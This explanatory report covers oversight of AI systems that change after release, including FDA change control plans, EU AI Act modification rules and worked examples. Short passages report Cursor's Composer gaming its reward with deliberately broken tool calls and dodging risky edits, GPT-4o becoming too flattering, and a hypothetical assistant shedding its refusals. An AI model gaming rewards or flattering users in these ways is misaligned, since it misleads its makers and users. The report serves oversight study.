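# Oversight of AI systems that keep learning after release: how it works, who could require it, and what it means for liability

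## How AI systems change after release and why a single approval is not enough

Oversight of AI systems that keep learning after release consists of the limits, tests, records and legal duties that apply to software whose behaviour changes after its first assessment. Most product regulation relies on a single assessment. A maker submits a product, a regulator or an outside body examines it, and the approval covers every copy sold, because every copy is the same. This works for a hip implant but less well for an AI system, because the maker, the customer or an automatic training process can change what the system does at any time after approval.

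Much of what a modern AI system does depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts until the outputs become useful. A language model also works through a harness, which consists of written instructions, tools and connecting code. Changing the weights or the harness can produce a different answer to the same question. Here, "update" means any change to a released system's weights, instructions, memory, tools or settings that can alter its behaviour.

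### Locked and adaptive systems

A locked system stays as it was when assessed until its maker deliberately replaces it. An adaptive system keeps learning after release, either automatically or because its maker retrains it repeatedly, and its behaviour changes as a result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines a locked algorithm slightly differently, as one that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use (quoted in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*). Only the second part of this definition fits chatbots well, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently without any change to its weights.

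The line between locked and adaptive systems is not sharp. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* classifies systems as adaptive whether they adjust their weights in near real time or their makers release retrained versions on a schedule. A maker that retrains once a year is in effect selling a series of locked products, and a regulator could review each one, but there would be no time to do so if the maker retrained every two hours.

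### The ways a released system changes

Periodic retraining is the most familiar kind of change. The maker gathers new data and feedback, trains a new version, tests it and releases it under a new label. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses GPT-4-0613, a dated version of an OpenAI model, as an example of a label that everyone can match to one fixed model. Hospitals retrain less regularly. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, updates to clinical prediction models have in practice mostly been one-off repairs, and any update could make the model worse.

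Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, retrains far more often. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains Tab by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded actions more likely. In a simplified version, Tab gets a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so training pushes Tab to show a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

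The method needs fresh data from the exact version in training, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Because release is part of training, an overseer has no finished product to examine before people use it.

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. They also describe two unintended habits. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because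 the reward function did not penalise Composer for code it had not written. Cursor runs every version through test suites before release, but it credits monitoring with catching the second habit. Although the stakes were low, these are observed cases of a commercial product learning something its maker did not intend, while much of the writing on this subject has discussed only hypothetical ones.

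A system can also adapt to one site or one user. Google's Vertex AI platform lets business customers tune the company's Gemini models by low-rank adaptation, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes as a thin layer of new trainable weights on top of a frozen base model. Two companies that tune the same Gemini model separately end up with different systems, and a test of the base model fully describes neither. The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that if ordinary use also tuned a model to each user, there would be at least as many models as users.

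Memory and harness changes do not alter the model's weights. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Notes like these are stored outside the model, which makes them much easier to correct. Someone can delete a harmful document from a database, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that there is no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

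A new harness can still matter a great deal. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser, a debugger and other tools. It became the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. The length of the model's reasoning can also change results. According to the same paper, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write.

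Vendors sometimes replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Cursor ships its new Composer versions behind a setting called Auto, so a programmer who picks Auto on Monday and again on Tuesday may be using two different models. In April 2025, OpenAI similarly updated GPT-4o for a much larger public, then rolled the update back within days because the model had become too flattering. A bank or hospital that builds its own software on a vendor's model can also get different results without changing its own code.

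The newest kind of change is a model that edits its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers on practice maths problems. In each session, the model could run code that read or replaced its weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times, for instance to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems. The researchers blocked ordinary training. In the main set of eight sessions, an automatic check tested the finished edit on hidden practice problems, and the model then submitted the edit or withdrew it. It withdrew the edit in five sessions. The best of the three edits it submitted raised its accuracy on 490 problems it had never seen from 57.2% to 63.8%.

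That edit raised a single setting by the same amount in every layer of one type. Afterwards, fewer answers ran past the length limit, so at least part of the gain probably came from answers finishing within it. A smaller model from the same family, with 9 billion parameters, submitted an edit that its own tests did not support, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. Both edits were made in an experiment, not in a product.

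Two other experiments from the same month support the same conclusion. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), each edited model wrote the next edit, and five rounds added 1.45 points on problems kept out of the process. *Self-WSP* (2026) reported far larger gains from a low start, with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rising from 11.8% to 61.0%. One edited model rose from 7.0% to 24.2% on a harder set of problems after only 16 of its weights were changed. This may be the most useful of the three results for oversight, because it means the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much the behaviour has changed. A rule that exempted updates because they changed few weights would miss some large changes in behaviour.

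No general-purpose model released so far appears to update its weights from everyday use. Wilf-Townsend found none in December 2025. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues still described current language models as largely static, and attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills as it learns new ones. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues also assumed that developers train a model once and then freeze it. Composer comes closest, but it is a specialised coding agent.

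### Drift around a system that stays the same

A locked system can also get worse through drift, which is a change in the data or surroundings it encounters. Drift can happen without any change to the system itself.

A locked system is a fixed rule that takes an input *x*, such as a scan, and guesses the correct answer *y*, such as whether the patient has the disease. How often the guess is right depends on the rule and on the mix of cases the system receives, meaning how common each kind of input is, *P*(*x*), and how inputs relate to correct answers, *P*(*y* | *x*). Covariate shift is a change in *P*(*x*), as when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see older patients. Concept drift is a change in *P*(*y* | *x*), as when a new strain of a virus produces symptoms that used to indicate something else.

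The effect can be large. Suppose a locked system flags 90% of the patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill, it raises 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so an alarm is right 69% of the time. In a general practice where 50 of every 1,000 are ill, the same software raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so an alarm is right only 32% of the time. A regulator could not detect this drop by comparing the two copies of the software, because they are identical.

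Drift can also take a long time to detect. In many fields of medicine, the ground-truth label (the correct answer used to score the system) arrives long after the prediction. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* treats this delay as a basic limit on how quickly anyone can reassess a system. The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on newer data, but that produces a system nobody has approved.

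### The update problem

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) named this difficulty the "update problem" in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, a short article in *Science*. After a regulator finds a medical AI system safe and effective, it must choose between authorising only the version it examined and authorising a system that goes on learning. Regulators seldom face this choice with drugs and ordinary devices.

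The common way to deal with change after release has been to lock the system. Every AI-based medical program that the FDA had reviewed by 2020 was locked, and *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a 2026 review, finds that most medical AI in use is still locked. Regulators in China and Japan also tend to approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*.

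*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes a strict rule in China, where a medical device may not learn while in use. A new algorithm normally needs a fresh submission to the regulator. New training data needs one if performance differs from the last registered version by a statistically significant amount, which appears to include improvements as well as declines. Such a rule harms patients whose hospitals run an outdated model while a better one awaits review. Europe's medical device rules assume a static product, and *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* warns that makers may freeze their models simply because no provision covers self-learning ones.

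Free learning has the opposite defect, because the approval stops describing the product. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes it, evaluators test a model *M* and write a report about *M*, while people use *M*′, then *M*″, and so on. The initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Most people who push back when it refuses a request are legitimate users, so over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, without anyone attacking it or deciding that it should. Nothing protects safety training from this process, since the same weights hold both the skills and the refusals. A reward that differs slightly from what the maker wanted causes this drift, and it also caused Composer's broken tool calls.

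Laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which sort models by the computing power used in training, have a related weakness. Wilf-Townsend notes that this figure becomes a less reliable sign of a model's abilities if the model gains new ones in use.

Babic and colleagues argued that the distinction between locked and adaptive software misses the main risks, which they identify as concept drift, covariate shift and instability. A model is unstable when small differences in the input produce large differences in the output, so that similar patients get different treatment. Locking the software removes none of these risks. They wanted regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans for future changes, but the FDA later built its system around such plans, which it calls predetermined change control plans. The argument for monitoring is strong for drift, since no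 plan written in advance can list every change in the outside world. It is weaker for updates, because monitoring detects a bad update only after it has reached patients, whereas testing beforehand can stop it.

### What oversight has to establish

One approval covers several matters at once for a locked product, because only one version exists and its maker chose everything in it. Oversight of a changing system has to establish four things separately.

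Oversight must establish what the maker may change. A maker might have permission to retrain on new scans but not to extend the system to a new disease, or to alter the weights but not the tools. Oversight must also establish whether a given change was safe, which requires comparing the new version with the baseline version that someone assessed. It must establish which version was running when a fault occurred, because an investigator who doesn't know this cannot reproduce the fault. With a release every two hours, a product like Tab could go through a dozen versions in a day. Finally, oversight must establish who is responsible when the behaviour that caused harm came partly from the maker's training, partly from a customer's data and partly from the habits of users who did not know they were teaching the system.

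## Approving changes in advance under US medical device rules

The FDA handles the update problem mainly by approving some changes in advance. A maker submits its device with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future changes and explains how the maker will test each one. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out those changes without asking again.

Without a plan, a US maker must generally file a new submission when a change alters the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model can easily have such an effect. The highest-risk devices go through premarket approval, the most demanding route. Most AI devices go through 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. Makers use a De Novo request for a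 new type of device that has no predicate. They can include a plan in any of these submissions. The plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, because makers can already make smaller changes without one and record them internally.

### From discussion paper to law

The idea dates from a discussion paper that the FDA published in April 2019. Zagoudis (2019) reported that the agency's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, described two AI products then in clinical use as locked. One looked for diabetic eye disease and the other for signs of stroke in CT scans. The FDA wanted a route for software that improves with data from real use. One part of its early plan listed the expected changes, and the other set out the methods for making them. *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives the first part's original name as "SaMD pre-specifications"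 (SaMD stands for software as a medical device).

Congress gave predetermined change control plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers only "planned changes", and the FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without them. A maker therefore cannot get approval for an unsafe or ineffective device by promising to improve it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

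Section 515C also requires a company using a competitor's device as its predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, not a version the competitor later changed under a plan. Otherwise, software that no regulator had examined could become the standard for the next product. A changed version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is an August reissue with the same three-part structure. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the guidance is nonbinding. In a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials told manufacturers that plans are also optional and that section 515C applies to all types of device, with or without AI.

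According to the FDA, a device that departs from its authorised plan would generally count as adulterated and misbranded. Selling such a device is illegal, and the agency can respond with a seizure or an injunction. A maker may still skip a planned change or file an ordinary submission for it instead.

### What a plan contains

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that monitors a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms.

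In the description of modifications, the maker lists the changes it intends to make. In this example, it would promise a significant drop in false alarms while keeping sensitivity (the share of real emergencies the program catches) within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and making each change specific enough to test. It generally accepts improvements in measured performance from retraining on the same type of input. It also accepts new sources of input, such as another manufacturer's scanner, and limited new types of input, such as the patient's age. A maker may also plan to tune the device for a subgroup of the patients it already serves. No planned change may take the device outside its intended use.

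The maker also states whether changes will be made to the devices manually, with a person reviewing or deciding on them, or automatically by software. The FDA's guidance covers automatic changes, which the agency also calls continuous learning, but the FDA says only that it will consider plans for them. It suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go.

A change can also be global (the same for every device on the market) or local (different for each hospital or patient). For local changes, the maker explains which local conditions justify them. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, from once a year or less to continuously. These choices largely determine how hard the device will be to oversee. A manual, global update produces one new version for people to test, while automatic, local updates could produce a different version in every hospital, with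 software determining whether each one is good enough.

The modification protocol sets out the methods in four parts: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. For the intensive care alarm, the maker would say where the new recordings will come from and how experts will decide which patients were really unstable. It would name the trigger for retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or an observed drift. It would also set the statistical tests and pass marks before seeing the results.

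Developers must not have access to the test data while they build the new version. If the maker plans to reuse the test data, the FDA asks how the maker will keep developers from learning too much about the data from repeated results. The maker compares each new version with the previous version and with the original device. The comparison with the original guards against bio-creep, in which many small declines add up to a large one.

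If a new version fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. The maker may repeat the test if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable because a corrupted file, for example, can make a test fail, but it relies on the maker to investigate itself honestly.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device. It also considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Two changes that are harmless separately might be harmful together. For example, an alarm retrained to ignore brief dips in blood oxygen could miss real dips if the maker also connects it to a new sensor that reports them as brief.

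### Telling users, and when the maker must come back

The FDA recommends that a device's labelling tell users that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After each update, the maker revises the labelling to describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The labelling should leave out planned changes not yet made, because they could mislead users about the version they are using. Public summaries of the authorisation should describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements.

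The FDA also gives makers a list of questions to consider, including whether users will see version information when they read the device's outputs, whether users can decline an update, and whether the maker has a rollback plan. These questions are useful for oversight, but a maker does not have to answer yes.

Before releasing a change, the maker has to check that the plan lists it and that the work followed the protocol and met its criteria. If so, the maker documents the change and releases it without FDA review. Otherwise, the maker will probably need a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too.

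In the FDA's intensive care example, the retrained program turns out to predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the maker must file a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions. In another example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for a particular group of patients. The plan lists this change, but the maker has to judge the results by a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it also needs a new submission.

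### Fibresolve, an update made under a plan

IMVARIA's Fibresolve has gone through this process. It analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs that is hard to distinguish from more than 200 related conditions. The FDA authorised it in 2024 through the De Novo route, with a plan for future changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the authorised version with its successor.

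Version 1 uses only the CT scan. Version 2 combines version 1's network with a new one that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath). If any of these is missing, the system uses version 1.

The main comparison was a non-inferiority test, which checks statistically that a new version is not worse than an old one by more than a stated margin. Let *p*₁ be the old version's sensitivity, *p*₂ the new version's, and *δ* the margin. The test starts by assuming that the new version is worse by at least the margin (*p*₂ − *p*₁ ≤ −*δ*), and the maker has to produce data that reject this assumption. To do this, the maker calculates a confidence interval for *p*₂ − *p*₁ and checks that the whole interval lies above −*δ*.

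In a non-inferiority test, a small study tends to count against the maker, because too few patients give a wide interval that is likely to extend below −*δ*. A maker could pass an ordinary test for a difference by studying too few patients to detect one.

IMVARIA's plan set the margin at 10 percentage points and required at least 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the tool correctly clears). The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres, 83 of whom had IPF. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling these patients 3,000 times.

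| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Paired difference (95% interval) | Lowest difference allowed | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) | −10 points | above 30% |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) | −10 points | above 80% |

Version 2 passed both non-inferiority tests comfortably and scored well above both floors. The data do not establish that it is better than version 1, because both intervals include zero. It found 37 of the 83 people with IPF, compared with 34 for version 1, and wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217, compared with 29. Among patients whose lung capacity was above 75% of the predicted value, both versions found only 11.8% of the IPF cases, so the extra inputs did not help with mild disease, which is the hardest to see on a scan.

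The margin for sensitivity was so generous that a new version with a true sensitivity just over 31% would still have counted as non-inferior, although it would have found about a quarter fewer IPF patients than version 1. IMVARIA tied the margin to the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. Oddly, this means that a smaller original study permits a larger decline later, because its interval is wider. For specificity, the 80% floor was stricter than the 10-point margin, which would have allowed a fall from 86.6% to 76.6%.

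Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues reused the patient cases that had supported the original authorisation. They argue that this is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision, and it allows a direct comparison on identical cases. However, registries and trials gathered the cases between 2005 and 2018, so the results are weak evidence of performance with today's patients and scanners. IMVARIA also knew how version 1 had performed on this group when it developed version 2, although none of the patients were in the training data. The paper describes the work as a paired validation, not an independent one.

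For 29 of the 300 patients, the lung measurement was missing and version 2 fell back on version 1. The two versions could not differ on those patients, which pulled the overall difference slightly towards zero. IMVARIA employees co-wrote the paper. None of this suggests that version 2 is unsafe, but a study of new patients by an independent team would give outsiders stronger evidence.

Both versions were locked. IMVARIA trained the new component on data from the same group of patients as version 1, so Fibresolve learned nothing from its use in hospitals. The case is good evidence that a plan can speed up an ordinary upgrade, but it offers little insight into the harder problem of software that keeps learning during use.

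### How many makers have a plan

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It identified 794 devices, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

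The researchers also checked whether the plans reported four elements that the FDA recommends. They found a list of modifications in 90% of plans, a modification protocol in 83%, a plan for notifying users in 74% and an impact assessment in 72%. All four appeared in 72% of plans. The FDA sees more than it publishes, so the missing elements may be in confidential files, but doctors and patients cannot check those. Of the plans that covered notification, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, which a busy radiologist could easily miss, and 30% on writing to users directly.

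Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity. They do not know the reason for it, since makers with different levels of experience had got plans authorised. Timing may be part of the explanation, because the final guidance appeared only in December 2024, about two-thirds of the way through the period they studied.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review with data up to April 2026, finds growth in the number of radiology AI devices with these plans. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 such devices in 2025. The review also counts 170 devices with plans across all fields of medicine, but that figure appears to include devices without AI.

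The same review scored public documents on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance, and the average score was 5. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or set a level of drift that would trigger retraining. This is a serious gap, because testing under a plan happens before a new version is released and cannot show how that version performs a year later. The FDA has separately called for evidence on how to measure performance in real use.

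### Whether any authorised device learns by itself

No authorised device is publicly known to learn automatically while in use. When the final guidance came out in December 2024, the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were locked. Later evidence supports this. Makers of radiology devices have mostly planned retraining, compatibility with more equipment and improvements to the algorithm. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, from November 2026, describes an authorised plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". Because the public summaries are incomplete, an exception could exist without outsiders knowing.

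Ground-truth labels also arrive slowly, which is a practical obstacle. For the Fibresolve patients, specialists reached the reference diagnosis through discussion, with surgical tissue available in 94.7% of cases. The median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. A version of Fibresolve that learned in hospitals would often get no feedback on a result for seven months. Coding tools such as Cursor's get feedback within seconds, which makes frequent retraining much easier.

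### Changes that nobody foresaw

In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for the device maker Philips, object that a plan covers only changes the maker can anticipate when applying for approval, and that makers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate them. Their examples are diagnostic models that learn continuously from new data and AI agents that consult databases such as PubMed, which other people keep updating. They add that American experience shows that a plan is only as flexible as the regulator will accept. They consider plans an improvement but say these do not resolve the conflict between rules written for fixed devices and software meant to evolve.

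The FDA sets the limit because it must judge safety before a product reaches patients. It must reach a finding on the device and every change in the plan, which it cannot do for a change nobody has described. The FDA also generally keeps planned changes within a device's indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, because it believes most changes to the indications would be too difficult to assess in advance.

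The objection is stronger for some systems than for others. Under a plan, the maker has to predict the kind of data, the method and the test, but not the exact weights that retraining will produce, which no one can predict. A model that keeps learning a single task from one type of scan could therefore in principle fit within a plan, if its automatic tests and guardrails were good enough. An agent that reads new research every day, or takes on tasks its maker never tested, is much harder to fit in, and a longer list of planned changes would not help much.

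Other regulators have adopted the same basic idea. In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published five joint guiding principles for these plans. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the principles are that anticipated changes should be clearly defined and verifiable, so they share the limit that Freyer and colleagues criticise.

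The EU may also start approving changes in advance. Under its current device rules, an update can count as a significant change and lead to a new conformity assessment, and Freyer and colleagues report that the cost often leads makers to sell a static model. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the medical device rules, which Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act already allows for high-risk AI. The proposal would also create regulatory sandboxes, where makers could test adaptive algorithms for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Freyer and colleagues also want the Commission to specify what evidence and monitoring a maker needs for software changes outside an agreed plan. The reform still needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which Freyer and colleagues expect in 2027 or 2028.

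## When a changed system must be assessed again under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, a high-risk AI system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. The Act makes an exception for some changes that the maker planned in advance. The requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so lawyers are still working out what counts as a substantial modification from the text of the Act and hypothetical examples.

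### Which systems the test covers

Some AI systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that must pass an outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices must. Others are high-risk because their intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The provider (the party that places the system on the market) may treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it decides that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, can overrule that decision.

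Other systems can change without a new conformity assessment because they never needed a first one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common types of AI agent to the EU laws that apply to them. It classes recruitment agents as high-risk, but not coding agents. Cursor's coding model Composer, which can learn from its users several times a day, would therefore probably fall outside the test. High-risk status depends on what a system is for, regardless of how fast it learns.

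### Substantial modification and the exception for planned learning

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. These requirements include accuracy, robustness, data governance and human oversight. Retraining could affect compliance by making a system less accurate for older people, even if its average accuracy rose.

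The word "affect" is open to interpretation, since an improvement also affects performance. Recital 128, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, is even broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, links the test to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a modified product counts as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and if the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. On this reading, many improvements would not require a new assessment. A maker also does not have to repeat tests on aspects of the product that the modification does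 not affect, so a second assessment could be much cheaper than the first.

Article 43(4) contains the exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. According to CERRE, the exception can cover learning from user feedback, as long as the changes stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

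The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", so the exception may not cover a provider that retrains a model by hand and then releases the result. That provider can still rely on Article 3(23), because a change it foresaw in the first assessment is not a substantial modification. Either way, the outcome depends on how the provider described future changes in that assessment.

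The exception resembles the US predetermined change control plan, but the FDA reviews and authorises each plan. Under Article 43, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without a notified body (an outside organisation with official authority to assess products). A vendor of recruitment software can therefore write and approve its own list of permitted changes.

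Even if a provider plans its changes properly, Article 15(4) still applies. It requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The newsletter article *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the example of a screening tool that receives outcome data only for the candidates it advanced.

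Suppose such a tool estimates that applicants with career gaps have a 30% chance of doing well in a job, when the true figure is 60%. If it advances only applicants whose estimated chance is above 50%, it never advances anyone with a gap, so it never receives the data that would correct its mistake. Its accuracy may also look good, because the vendor can measure it only on the people the tool advanced. The vendor could correct the mistake by advancing a random sample of lower-scoring applicants and learning from their results.

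Article 15 sets no numerical limit on how much bias may remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

### When a customer becomes the provider

A company that modifies somebody else's system can take over the provider's duties. Under Article 25, this happens when a deployer (the party that uses the system in its own work) or another third party makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system. It also happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general chat system and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even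 though the underlying model has not changed.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. Under a 2026 amendment, it must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. These duties don't apply if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. However, Article 25(4) requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the help they will give, and it has no matching exemption. CERRE therefore finds it unclear whether a vendor that forbids high-risk uses could still have to cooperate when its system becomes part of a high-risk product.

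Article 25 also assumes that someone makes the modification. A system that learns automatically from a customer's data can change without anyone deciding to change it. The vendor designed the learning process and the customer supplied the data, but the article does not make clear which of them modified the system.

### Recruitment software and smaller changes

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the software to assess current employees for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to count as a substantial modification. Promotion is a separate use under Annex III, and the new data and video analysis could alter the software's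 performance and risks. The retailer, which may know little about AI regulation, would then have a provider's duties.

CERRE also describes four smaller changes and leaves open how the test applies to them. In one, the retailer still assesses only outside applicants but extends the software to every job it advertises. The main question is whether this changes the intended purpose, because the vendor had the software assessed for entry-level shop roles. The use stays within the same Annex III item, but the Act sets no threshold for expansion within an item. A tool that ranks shop assistants well may be poor at ranking accountants, so there is a good case for treating the extension as a substantial modification.

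Routine retraining is easier to plan for in the first assessment. The retailer's HR department retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications, the same kind of data as before, but the new version may perform slightly better or worse for some demographic groups. If the first assessment covered this retraining and set limits on such shifts, the retailer does not need a new assessment as long as the model stays within those limits. Otherwise, whether it needs one depends on whether the shift affects compliance, which the retailer can find out only by testing the new version on each group.

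The department might instead adjust the scoring weights, which set how much each criterion counts towards an applicant's rank, and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Both are settings the vendor provides, so neither the code nor the training data changes. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 20 men and 18 women make the shortlist under the original cut-off. Women are then 90% as likely as men to make it. If 50 men and 35 women make it under a lower cut-off, the figure falls to 70%. The vendor could argue that it foresaw the use of its own settings. This argument is convincing if the vendor tested the full range of settings, but much less so if it tested only the default.

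In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer version, and the change significantly affects accuracy. CERRE considers that the exception for continuous learning might apply. That seems a poor fit, because the vendor has replaced the old model, which has not learned anything. The vendor would more plausibly argue that it foresaw the replacement in its first assessment. It could have specified then which tests a new model must pass, but it could not have assessed the new model itself, which did not yet exist.

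### Four connected systems in a hospital

Checking each system separately can miss harm that spreads from one to another. CERRE imagines a hospital with four high-risk systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk of death within 30 days and of major complications. System B takes this estimate into account when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients after surgery, with tighter alarm thresholds for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's results to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

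A's vendor recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, making it more accurate for elderly people. A plan declared in advance covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of B and C validated their products with A's old scores. Suppose C applies tight thresholds to patients whose risk is above 10%, and A's estimate for an 80-year-old falls from 12% to 8%. C would then apply looser thresholds to that patient and might warn the nurses later than before. The patient could be worse off even though the new estimate may be more accurate and C's software has not changed.

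It is hard to say which system has been modified here, or who should respond. CERRE finds that the Act has few rules on how companies should notify one another of changes. A's vendor could plan to test connected systems before each update, but it would have to know which products every hospital had connected. Each hospital knows its own, but it may lack the technical access to test them.

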